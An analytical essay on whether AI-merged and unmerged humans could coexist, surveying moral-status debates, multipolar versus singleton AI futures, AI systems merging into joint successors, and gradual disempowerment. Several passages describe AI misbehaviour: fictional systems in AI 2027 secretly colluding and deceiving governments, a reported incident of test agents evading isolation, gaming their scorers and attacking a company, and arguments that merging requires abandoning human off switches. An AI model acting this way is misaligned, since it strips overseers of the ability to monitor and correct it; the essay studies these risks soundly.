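Agar is responding to Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher who holds that nothing has higher moral status than a person. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons, and answer to others for their conduct, is a person, and being better at these things doesn't raise their status. A brilliant judge, for example, has no stronger right to life than a slow-witted neighbour. On this view, an enhanced human would have the same status as everyone else.

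The philosopher Thomas Douglas finds this unconvincing. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement changes a being's status, from a weak one, above which only a very large improvement does. Agar illustrates the weak kind with a language school that has introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough moves up. The equal status of all people living today fits both kinds of threshold, because nobody has yet gone far beyond the human range, so it cannot show that equality would survive enhancement. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* sets out an older difficulty with thresholds, which is that it seems arbitrary to give full status to a being that just reaches the required level and deny it to one that falls slightly short.

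Douglas doesn't accept Agar's conclusion either in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), pointing out that monkeys are badly off partly because humans mistreat them, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. If morality required post-persons to compensate ordinary people for any harm, ordinary people might be no worse off overall. Even if they were worse off, the post-persons' rich lives might outweigh the loss.

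These two replies have different consequences for peace. Compensation would give ordinary people less reason to fight, because the arrival of post-persons would not leave them worse off. If their loss is only outweighed by someone else's happiness, they still bear it and may well resist. Douglas describes a milder loss in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*. Adults run political systems that children cannot take part in, and superenhanced beings might claim a similar right to set up arrangements too complex for ordinary people to follow. Losing a say in government is a more likely grievance than medical experiments, and people have often fought over it.

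The likelihood of war depends less on which philosopher is right than on what the merged come to believe, and they could reject Buchanan's view even if it is correct. Bostrom takes some comfort from history, since Western societies have extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. But in those cases people who already had full status were accepting others as equals, whereas the unmerged would be asking a group with greater abilities not to demote them.

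### From genes to AI partners

Several writers on enhancement discuss machines as well as genes. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) counts integration with technology as a form of robust enhancement, and Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, mention implanted computer chips. But most of the detailed arguments are about biology, and some of the most reassuring ones fail when applied to AI.

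Kornienko makes the fullest case that enhancement is unlikely to create a separate superhuman species. Something would have to stop the enhanced from having children with ordinary humans, a condition called reproductive isolation. Two random people differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA, and she argues that even a difference of 6 million, which enhancement is very unlikely to produce, might not be enough to make a new species. She also argues that parents would choose different traits for their children, such as musical talent, strength or kindness, so the enhanced would have too little in common to form a bloc. Only a totalitarian government that controlled reproduction could make them alike.

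Merging with an AI system does not affect a person's fertility, so merged and unmerged people could go on marrying and raising families together, which would make the two groups less distinct. But the argument from variety applies poorly to merging. Parents choose traits one child at a time, while a developer can supply the same model to hundreds of millions of people and change it for all of them at once. Such central control is ordinary in commercial software, whereas with genes it would require a tyranny. Members of a merged group could therefore become more alike in their values than any population that genetic enhancement is likely to produce.

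Kornienko also observes that mathematicians and professional basketball players have not formed supremacist movements, though they far exceed the average in ability and have plenty of chances to organise. She finds that such movements draw more on people with little money, education or status. This gives some reason to think that enhanced people would not attack the unenhanced. But if disadvantage feeds violent movements, the people who have fallen behind are the likelier attackers, as de Garis predicts.

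The biggest difference between genetic enhancement and merging with an AI is that the AI can be updated. A genetic change made in an embryo lasts for life, and the child takes about two decades to grow up, so others have time to learn what enhanced people are like and adjust the law. *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (Rueda, 2022) warns that posthumans may not value what humans value now, but it is about changes over a very long time and leaves open whether the two populations would live in peace. An AI partner's values could change overnight. A merged group that sincerely regards the unmerged as equals may stop doing so after an update, and its members might not notice that they had changed their minds. An update could also make a hostile group friendlier, so this doesn't show that merged people would be more dangerous on average, but it does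 mean that their good behaviour now is weaker evidence of how they will behave next year.

Merging might also be easier to undo. People can stop consulting a chatbot unless they have come to depend on it completely, and surgeons can remove some implants. If many people moved back and forth between the two groups, the unmerged would find it hard to see the merged as another species.

*Weak transhumanism* notes an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement might lower a person's moral status, the opposite of the change Agar fears. On a view like Buchanan's, someone who has stopped making their own judgements seems less like an accountable person. Unmerged people might conclude that the human they knew is gone, and that attacking what remains isn't murder. De Garis's Terrans think much the same about the baby with the grain of sand.

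### A sharp line, a short window and no guarantee

A war between camps requires people to know who belongs to which. Bostrom's continuum makes that difficult, and delegation to AI makes it harder still, because people delegate to different degrees and others can't see it. But people can draw a sharp line even where no natural one exists. Kornienko notes that racists have treated groups of humans as separate subspecies without any genetic basis, and she expects that the public might see enhanced people in the same way. A government could also create a line by accident, such as by barring anyone with an implant from the army or making heavy users of AI register. We would need evidence to know whether people would actually divide over merging rather than over nationality, religion or which AI system they use.

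War is most likely when people become frightened just before they become helpless, because they then have only a short time in which a first strike could work. In de Garis's story, the Terrans' alarm and their enemies' strength both grow as the machines improve. If the Terrans become alarmed early, they have time to try laws and treaties, but if they become alarmed late, they have already lost and would gain nothing by attacking. Suppose the unmerged group's share of power falls from 60% to 10%. If the fall took thirty years, the group would lose less than 2 percentage points a year, and it could try an agreement, watch how it worked and still be able to fight if it failed. If the fall took two years, the group would have to decide almost at once whether to fight.

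Even then, the unmerged would have little reason to attack if they trusted that they would be safe once they were weak. Laws, a shared belief in equality or a promise of compensation could reassure them, but all three depend on the stronger side continuing to honour them. With merged groups, the unmerged would also have to trust whoever controls the updates. They might do so if they could inspect and block each update before it took effect, and expected to keep that power after losing most of their other powers.

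## The view that several rival groups are safer than one

Some writers expect rivalry to give powerful groups reasons of their own to protect unmerged humans, because a group that wanted to harm them would have to worry about rivals who might stop it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a future with many AI systems of "varying but roughly equivalent power". It observes that most writing on AI has instead assumed that a single system takes over the world.

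### One chance in ten

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this view in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a single superintelligent system is to end up in control. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of safety. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side and can act as its advocates. Humans could also join coalitions with systems that don't share their values, as small states do in international politics. Both arguments assume that several systems survive, which in the paper's model depends on whether the leader can attack before its rivals have built defences.

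The argument works only if a minority of allies is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that a "critical mass" of systems must be aligned, but they don't say how large it has to be. The table shows humanity's chance of reaching three possible thresholds if each system has an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Number of AI systems | At least one aligned | At least a fifth aligned | More than half aligned |
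|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.01% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

If humanity needs only one aligned system as an ally, every extra system improves its chances. If it needs a fifth of them to be aligned, ten systems are better than one but a hundred are far worse, because the aligned share of a hundred will almost certainly be close to a tenth. If it needs a majority, a single system is safest. The four-actor example contains three AI systems, counting the two that North and South have merged with, so if humanity needed a majority, its chance of safety would be 3%, compared with 10% for a single system. The table also treats all systems as equally powerful. If aligning a system takes extra time and money, the aligned tenth may hold less than a tenth of the power.

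The systems' independence is also doubtful. Mark Zuckerberg writes in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that AI companies copy and absorb each other's innovations within months. If ten companies all use the same training method, and it works for all of them or for none, humanity's chance of having at least one ally goes back to 10%. If the ten systems are equally likely to share a fate in this way or to be independent, the chance is about 38%. A shared method therefore reduces the advantage of having several systems, but it doesn't make them worse than one. If humanity needs a majority of the systems as allies, a shared method even helps, because one that works would make allies of all ten.

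*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) predicts that there will be many specialised agents, because the most advanced models cost too much to use for most tasks. If developers make those agents by adjusting the same few models, the agents will add much less safety than one would expect from their number.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that rival systems might fight for a long time without anyone winning, and that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" even with many systems on its side. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, it may be safer to take a one-time risk on a single system. Suppose there are ten independent systems and one ally is enough, so humanity starts with a 65% chance of survival. If every year also brings a 2% chance of a war that kills everyone, humanity's chance of survival drops below 10% after 93 years. At 1% a year, it takes about 186 years. Several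 systems are safer over the long run only if the yearly risk of such a war is very low or keeps falling.

The result is worse still if one hostile system could destroy humanity, perhaps by releasing an engineered disease, because each added system is then another danger. Even if each of ten systems independently had a 90% chance of being aligned, all ten would be aligned only 35% of the time.

The thought experiment also counts only systems aligned with humanity as a whole. Even if North and South both had perfectly loyal systems, unmerged humans would still have no advocate and would have to rely on coalitions.

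### Rivals as protectors

A student dissertation by Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, gives reasons AI systems might protect people without caring about them. If one system tried to exterminate humanity, a rival might interfere because it expected the extermination to help its enemy more than itself. Systems busy with each other might also leave people alone long enough for humanity to recover some strength. Wu thinks rivals would be useful even if every system meant well. For example, a system asked to make people happy might decide to keep them drugged, and the others could overrule it.

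These protections depend on how much the unmerged matter to the contest. If they held a tenth of the world's power, they could decide the contest between North and South, so each side would have some reason to keep the other from seizing them. Their fate would hardly affect either side if they held only a thousandth. Either side could also destroy them to keep their resources from the other. Carlsmith points out that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI to an invasive species, because companies design it to do the things that people do. According to the paper, agreements between humans and AI would probably last only while both sides gain from them, and very unequal conflicts between human groups have usually gone badly for the weaker one.

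### A law that the strong also need

The economist Robin Hanson hopes law will keep the peace between humans and machines. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he complains that people's obsession with whether machines will share human values distracts them from more useful worries. He would make the division between the two less noticeable and have both use the same institutions. Machines with different goals will need property rights and courts to deal with each other. If the same rules also protect people, a machine that breaks them to rob people weakens its own protection.

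Hanson explains in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* why majorities seldom rob or kill a small minority such as retirees, even though they could. Organising the attack takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. One successful attack also makes the next one easier to organise, so participants have to worry about becoming victims later. If the victims are well integrated into society, they will hear of the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another target. Killing them would also hurt the many people who work with or love them.

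In the four-actor example, South would be wise to refuse to help North destroy the unmerged group, because South could be attacked next. Suppose North and South destroy the group and split its 10 units of power equally. North now has 45, South has 35 and the independent AI system still has 20. South has gained 5 units but lost a possible ally with 10 units. If North and the AI system later attack South, they will have 65 units against its 35. If the unmerged group had survived and sided with South, the two would have had 40 against 60.

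North and South might still go ahead if they were confident that the killing would stop there. A sharp legal line between merged and unmerged people would give them that confidence, because no similar line would separate North from South. In a 1994 essay about uploads (digital copies of human minds), Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart or have different cultures. He recommended letting uploads work, borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. The equivalent advice here would be to keep merged and unmerged people in the same towns and under the same courts. One reader replied that genocide has been common over the past two centuries, so the restraint Hanson describes often fails.

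Hanson wrote that legal and military deterrence are robust ways to prevent violence. Bostrom (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, asked him whether he really believed that a somewhat malicious AI would leave humans alone because harming them was illegal and "the police would come and get it". Hanson's argument assumes that machines gain power gradually and obey the law at each step. In the example, the others can still enforce the law against North if they unite. If North's share rose from 40 to 60, the law would protect the unmerged only as long as North wanted it to. AI systems that learned to merge with each other might not need the law at all.

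*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes a different objection, that people would gain far more from shared values than from trade under a shared law. Trading with the world economy is good, but it would be much better if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing you. This is true and is a reason to try for shared values. Hanson's proposal is still useful as insurance, because a law can protect people from a group whose values they have failed to influence.

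### Trade by consent and better defences

In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson base their proposal on voluntary cooperation, in which nobody takes part in an exchange without agreeing to it. The Foresight Institute, a technology charity that runs a book club on the work, says that powerful technologies bring two dangers as they spread, the harm they can do and authoritarian attempts to control them. The book's answer includes "cryptocommerce", which uses cryptography to let people and AI systems trade securely without a central authority. For example, South could place a payment under the control of a program that releases it only after North delivers the promised computing time. Neither would have to trust the other or find a court that both accept.

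A program can settle such a trade because it holds the money and can check the delivery. It can't check whether North has moved troops, and it can't stop an invasion. Consent is also worth less when refusing means ruin. If unmerged workers can find a job only by merging, they may agree freely in the legal sense and still wish that nobody had offered them the option.

The updated online version of *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) links the book to d/acc, a programme started by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, and to favour those that help defenders more than attackers. Better defences would reduce the danger that one hostile system could destroy everyone. Suppose nine of ten systems are hostile and each has a 20% chance of succeeding. Humanity has a 13% chance of surviving all nine. If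 better defences cut each attacker's chance to 2%, humanity's chance rises to 83%.

In a later essay, *Balance of Power*, Buterin worries about three forces that drive progress but become dangerous when they grow too strong. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* lists them as the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* reports that his remedies include spreading technology more widely. He also proposes adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a dominant company's system without its permission. It could let merged people connect an implant to a different AI system or move years of memories out of a chatbot. A group whose members can leave has to treat them better, and its leaders would find it harder to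 take them into a war they oppose.

### A superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg would spread power further, to individuals. He argues that no superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and any system must put some of them first. Meta therefore plans to give each person an agent that pursues that person's own goals. As an analogy, he says that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win a lawsuit even when they were in the wrong, but he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He applies the same argument to cybersecurity, and mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recently relied on widely available models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

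The comparison with a lawsuit assumes a judge whom both sides obey, and North and South have no such judge. The argument from cybersecurity is better, since someone who finds a flaw in a program can often fix it quickly. But people can't patch their bodies against a new disease in the same way. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials, developing cures faster and adjusting the strategy if harmful examples emerge. The adjustment could come too late if the first example is a pandemic.

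PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the essay compares control by one owner with access for everyone, but omits the case where everyone has access and some have much more. Meta's plan would make access unequal, because it intends to offer free versions and auction additional computing power. Meta also has a commercial stake in the argument. Fortune (2026) describes it as a long-time supporter of open-source AI that has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

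Billions of personal agents would also provide few independent checks if they all ran on Meta's models and changed with the same updates. Zuckerberg partly answers this by hoping several laboratories will build models with different values, which could check each other. There would then again be a small number of large groups, each merged with one company's system.

### When rivals set the pace

Competition might keep any one group from ruling, yet people could still lose control of AI because of it. Zuckerberg concedes much of this. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't let its system use a lot of computing power to do so will "inherently fall behind". He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same energy. A laboratory with 2% of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 200 units, against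 98 for everyone else combined.

Merged groups would face the same pressure in ordinary business. Suppose North's members let their AI partners sign contracts within seconds, while South's members insist on reading them first. South loses customers, so its members stop reading the small contracts and later the large ones. North's lead shrinks, so its members drop another check. Nobody wanted to give up control, but each step made sense given what the other group had done. Unmerged people would face similar pressure to merge. Some AI safety researchers call the outcome gradual disempowerment, because people lose their influence without anyone seizing it.

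This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by making a certain choice, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both make it. Suppose each group gets 10 if both keep human review and 7 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that group gets 14 and the other gets 4. South does better by dropping review whatever North does, since it gets 14 instead of 10 if North keeps review and 7 instead of 4 if North drops it. North reasons the same way, so both drop review and get 7 instead of 10.

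At the end of such a race, North might still have 40 units of power and South 30. The balance would be intact, but the groups' human members would no longer decide anything. If South refused to join the race, the balance might fail. If North grew by 10% a year and South by 5%, North would go from a third stronger than South to more than twice as strong in ten years. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the problem is harder than past arms control because the number of AI developers is large and growing and none of them can coordinate the rest.

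*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma". Nobody can predict what competing systems will do, but a single system would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever controlled it would be tempted to abuse that power. Defenders of rivalry can therefore admit that the race is dangerous and still prefer rivalry to a single system. They have several ideas for slowing the race.

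Part of Zuckerberg's argument is that people won't trust a personal agent that acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the companies must have solved alignment. But the users whom Sharma and colleagues studied rated the more disempowering conversations more highly, so customers may reject an agent that disobeys them and keep one that slowly takes over their decisions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) discusses a similar hope, that the market will weed out uncooperative AI systems. It argues that selection produces cooperation only under certain conditions, and that the way companies deploy AI violates them.

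Zuckerberg also wants laboratories to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. A group can do this against a rival that uses everything for self-improvement only if it has more than twice the rival's capacity. If power in the example consisted entirely of computing capacity, North would have to use 30 of its 40 units to match South, which would leave a quarter for its people.

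Institutions look more promising. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* accepts that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing, and recommends tools such as reputation systems and rules that reward cooperation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes several overlapping centres of authority, so that another can step in if one fails. These centres would coordinate to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power but otherwise leave societies free to experiment. North and South could likewise agree on a minimum of human review and differ on everything else.

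A modest penalty might make such an agreement hold. If a group lost 5 units for dropping review in the game above, it would get 9 instead of 14 when the other side kept review, and 2 instead of 7 when both dropped it. Each group would then do better by keeping review, whatever the other did. The other groups would have to detect the breach, which is difficult when the review happens inside a merged person's head. They could then impose the penalty together by cutting off trade, as long as the offender still needed to trade with them.

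## The view that rivalry will end in a single power

A balance between rivals protects unmerged people only while the rivals stay separate. AI systems might combine because it takes fewer resources than competing, and people could then face a single power even though no one had lost a war. One group could also conquer the others, or the groups could set up a world government to keep from fighting each other.

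### Trading and merging

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AI systems to cooperation between companies. Two companies can trade, but they have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses a company suffers when its staff pursue their own interests instead of the company's.

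Dai argued that AI systems could merge without lasting agency costs by building a new system with exactly the goals they had agreed on, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. They would only need to check the new system's design while building it, which he thought much easier than proving what program a rival is already running. He concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one. This kind of merger replaces the original systems, whereas a person who merges with an AI system continues as part of the pair.

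Dai describes a system's goals with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. If two systems score an outcome at U₁ and U₂, their successor tries to maximise w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂. The two systems agree in advance on the weight w, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose two AI systems, Red and Blue, both want resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of that, and Red would win with probability 0.6. The winner would take the remaining 80, so fighting gives Red 48 on average and Blue 32. If they instead build a joint successor that weights their goals 60 to 40 and divides the resources in the same proportion, Red gets 60 and Blue gets 40. Both do better because they avoid losing the 20.

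Red and Blue could also avoid the war by drawing lots, with a 60% chance that Red takes everything. But if nobody can enforce the result, Red can lose the draw and attack anyway. It would then gain control 84% of the time, either by winning the draw (60%) or by losing it and winning the war (24%). Blue would foresee this and refuse to draw lots. A successor solves the problem because Red has already given up the assets it would need for an attack.

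A weight of 60% does not always produce 60% of the resources, however. If each system values every extra unit as much as the last, a unit spent on Red's goals adds 0.6 to the successor's score and a unit spent on Blue's adds only 0.4. The successor would then spend everything on Red, and Blue would have done better to fight. The split would be 60–40 if each system's score were the logarithm of its resources, so that extra units mattered less the more it had. Otherwise the two could let a draw with 60–40 odds decide whose goals the successor pursues, which gives the same split on average, or they could write fixed shares into its design.

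The same problem could hurt the unmerged group, which holds a tenth of the power in the four-actor example. Even if the AI systems included it in a merger and gave its interests a weight of 10%, it might receive nothing. It would be much safer with a guaranteed share.

### Who gets left out

Dai later argued that if AI systems can settle their differences by merging, they don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't rely on those laws for protection as Hanson had hoped they could. Dai added that AI systems that people can still correct may be unable to merge with systems that people can't correct.

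Suppose South can shut down its AI system or change the system's goals, and the system wants to merge with the independent one. If South kept an off switch for the successor, the independent system would refuse the deal, because South could turn off something meant to serve that system too. If South gave up the switch, it could no longer fix the successor's mistakes. North and South would have a similar problem with each other, since each would want its own switch.

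Groups that keep control of their AI could therefore fall behind those that give it up. If South released its system and that system merged with the independent one, the merged system would have 50 units of power to North's 40. North would then have a reason to release its own system and try to join the merger. European empires divided up other peoples' lands while still fighting one another, and humans could end up in the position of those peoples.

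But South's people could join the deal if, in exchange for a guaranteed share, they agreed to a successor they couldn't switch off. They would still have to get its values right the first time. Dai's argument doesn't show that people must be left out, but it does show that by joining they would lose one of their main protections, the chance to correct mistakes.

### Whether a merged person could join

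Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could adopt a common goal, as long as someone, perhaps a third party they all trusted, could verify that each had changed. He called this "voluntary borgification". He thought it might stop before everyone belonged to one group, because the last two groups would have no third party left to trust.

A merged person is only partly able to do this. Engineers can retrain the AI partner and let the other side inspect it, but nobody can rewrite a human brain to a specification or check that it has the agreed goals. Suppose North and South retrain all their AI partners to pursue a common goal. If North's people still have the final say, South has to worry that they will change their minds and redirect their AI partners. The deal is more secure if North's people have no say. But Altman's case for merging depends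 on people keeping their influence, and that influence would make a merged person harder to trust in this kind of deal.

People could partly avoid this by committing their property instead of their minds. Someone who has irrevocably handed over their computing power and weapons can't do much damage if they later regret it, just as someone who puts money into an irrevocable trust can't simply take it back. North's people would still need to know that the successor would honour the agreement. They would probably have to rely on their AI partners to check, and those partners might prefer a different agreement.

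### A treaty between fictional AI systems

*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, imagines such a deal. It is fiction, so it can show how a merger might work but not how likely one is. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems both pursue goals their developers never intended. They secretly agree to support each other against humans, while each persuades its own country's leaders that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the two systems propose to end the arms race by replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Both governments believe it will serve their people, but it serves a compromise between the two systems' goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

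Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the replacement itself is the tricky part. Each side would have to watch the other switch its computers to the successor, and either might back out halfway. Suppose Red has 60 units of computing power and Blue has 40, and Red breaks the deal after converting 30% of its computers. Red has 42 units left and faces 58, because the 18 it converted now enforce the treaty and Blue has 40 more.

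Breaking the deal gets riskier as the replacement goes on, but Blue, the weaker side, is still vulnerable at the start. Until Red has converted a sixth of its computers, it can outmatch everything that would oppose it. Blue is no worse off than before the treaty, as long as it hasn't disarmed first.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, includes some people in the deal. An AI system loyal to the United States negotiates with two hostile systems and reports the terms to the White House, which accepts them. The hostile systems leave Earth alone and receive 50% and 25% of the resources in space. The remaining 25% goes to the United States and its allies, and a new AI system enforces the split.

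This scenario suggests that a group with a controllable AI system could still get a place in such a deal. But although the hostile systems would probably lose a war, they get three-quarters of space because the American system dislikes risk and cares about the people a war would kill. The Chinese government's own AI system conceals the deal from it, and the government later falls from power. An AI system loyal to one group of people may bargain away the interests of everyone else.

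### Goals, weights and copies

Some people doubt that AI systems could combine their goals as neatly as Dai's formula suggests. Current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody knows how to extract a utility function from one, or whether it has one. Dai later suggested that AI systems might find the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of those judgements. They wouldn't have to write their goals down, though they would probably have to inspect each other's networks to choose fair weights.

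Dai expected that if some systems had goals that were easy to separate and combine, they would outcompete the rest, because they could merge and avoid losses from conflict. This argument only works if cheats can be excluded. A system that benefits from cooperation without contributing does better than one that contributes, so competition could favour the cheat instead. The approach in *AI 2027* assumes less about systems' existing goals. It uses a treaty as the specification that a superhuman system is trained to follow, but nobody can yet reliably train such a system to follow a specification.

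Even if the systems could combine their goals, they would still have to agree on how much weight each goal gets. Red won't accept less than the 48 it expects from war, and Blue won't accept less than 32, so both would prefer any division that gives Red between 48 and 68 to fighting, which leaves 20 units to bargain over. A system that cares about the victims of a war would be in a weaker bargaining position. If the deaths would be as bad for Blue as losing 15 units, it would accept as little as 17, and Red could demand up to 83.

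The two systems might also disagree about facts and want to bet on them. Suppose Red thinks a new energy source has an 80% chance of working and Blue thinks it has a 20% chance. They could agree that Red's share of resources will rise from 60% to 70% if the source works and fall to 50% if it fails. Red then expects an average share of 66%, up from 60%, and Blue expects 46%, up from 40%, so both accept the bet. After many such bets, the better forecaster would hold most of the resources. A human group that joined a merger and predicted badly could lose nearly all its share without anyone breaking the agreement.

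Enforcement may also be harder against AI systems than against people. Police can find a person, who has only one body, but an AI system can copy itself onto computers around the world, so it could sign a treaty and leave behind hidden copies that never accepted it. The best reply is that a hidden copy with few resources can do little against a successor that runs most of the world's computers and is looking for it. This is reassuring if the concern is control of energy and computing power, but less so if it is a weapon that a small group could build in secret.

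### What present systems can do together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks cooperated without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

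Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. The agents also made rules about who could change shared files and who could veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

The coordination was uneven, though. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Some agents ignored requests to wait, and at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The record was so large that Wijk and colleagues had to use an AI model to analyse it, and they warn that the model may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were.

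These agents are weak evidence about whether systems with different values would merge. They all came from OpenAI, and about 95% were copies of one internal model. Many had impossible tasks, so they shared the aim of tricking the program that scored them. One OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained its agents to work together in some situations. None of the agents replaced itself with a joint successor or permanently gave up its own goal.

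The incident is better evidence about what could happen inside one merged group. If all of North's members were partnered with copies of the same AI system, those copies might cooperate on a plan that their human partners knew nothing about. North could then act as a single power in a war that few of its human members had chosen.

### Gradual change and human control

Some people who expect AI systems to become good at cooperating think they will improve gradually, not merge suddenly, so power will also concentrate gradually. People would see this happening and could limit how closely AI systems work together. If people gave up control of the world at all, they would do so when AI systems cooperated only somewhat better than humans do. Laws and trade might then still suit even the strongest systems better than war. The outcome would be much worse if AI systems learned to merge perfectly while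 people were still relying on them to compete.

The July incident gives this view some support, because the cooperation was far from perfect and OpenAI could study it afterwards. But it also shows that pulling back may be hard, because even gradual improvement can outpace the people trying to control it. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI moved to a fresh system, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July other agents had found new ways to communicate, and the attack began three days later.

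People would also have to want to pull back. A group that stopped its AI system from cooperating with others might lose business or military strength to groups that didn't, much as a group that insists on human review falls behind one that drops it. Although gradual change gives people time to agree on common limits, it gives no single group a reason to limit itself first.

### Conquest and world government

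Rivalry could also end in a single power even if no AIs merged with each other. North is weaker than the other three actors combined, but it could win by defeating them one at a time or by growing until it was stronger than all of them combined.

The long-run argument for a single power is that rivals may compete for centuries, but one decisive victory would end the competition if the winner could then stop new rivals from arising. If each year brought a 1% chance of such a victory, the total chance would be 63% after one century and 95% after three. The argument fails if the yearly chance falls fast enough. If it started at 1% and halved every 20 years, the total would never rise above about 25%. Defences could therefore preserve several powers indefinitely, but only if they kept improving.

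In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thinks a single authority is more likely than not to form eventually. He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and controls such things as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be one, but so could a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Even a moral code could qualify if nearly everyone followed it and treated other followers better than outsiders. Merged groups could therefore form a singleton without a war or a constitution if their AI partners all came to hold the same values.

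Bostrom's historical evidence is that people have organised themselves in larger and larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend has not been steady. The United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193, largely because empires broke up, and it has no power to stop its strongest members from fighting. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a single authority easier to establish, but that cryptography could make central control harder.

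### The case for a single authority

Bostrom's main reason for wanting a good singleton is that it could solve problems that separate powers may be unable to. It could stop arms races, which waste resources even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a scramble to colonise space that would use up the resources the colonists were competing for. If the world created it before anyone gained a decisive lead, it could also share the benefits of new technology more fairly than a conqueror would.

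A single authority could also stop competition from pushing humanity in a direction that nobody wants. For example, it could keep North and South from racing each other to drop human review. But it would have to be stronger than both, and they would need a reason to trust it with that strength.

Bostrom thinks such an authority could act only to keep the peace, and people might hardly notice it from day to day. It could also contain many societies with different goals, as a liberal democracy contains people who disagree. North and South might then keep their own values and lose only the ability to attack each other or the unmerged.

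### One set of values for good

The main danger is that the authority turns out to be bad. When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, other countries can overtake it, show its people a better example, take in those who leave or even intervene. Bostrom points out that none of these protections would work against a bad singleton, because no independent power would exist outside it. He adds that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

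Even a well-meaning authority could lock in a mistake. The major powers of 1750 all tolerated slavery, and if they had founded a permanent world government, it might have protected slavery forever. People today may be making errors that their descendants will find just as terrible. If North conquered the world next year, its values would be safe from later criticism, even if its members would eventually have rejected them.

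Merging could make these values especially hard to change. An authority that controlled everyone's AI partners would know much of what people were thinking, and it could discourage an objection before anyone else heard it. It could also use updates to make people content with its rule. A joint successor of the kind Dai described might not avoid this danger. It would weight each party's values according to that party's strength on the day of the deal, and groups that were weak or absent that day might have no later chance to gain a say.

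A democratic constitution, protected regions and a right to change the authority's goals would all reduce the risk. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, is meant to avoid both a race and a single ruler. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Reversibility would let people correct a bad arrangement.

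Groups also have more to lose if the winner might rule permanently. A country that expects to recover from a defeat within a generation may prefer surrender to a ruinous war. But if North's victory would settle everyone else's future for ever, South and the unmerged group might fight even with little chance of winning. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be damaging when its opponents are powerful, and that trying to prevent one could be damaging too.

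## Why groups that would gain from peace might still fight

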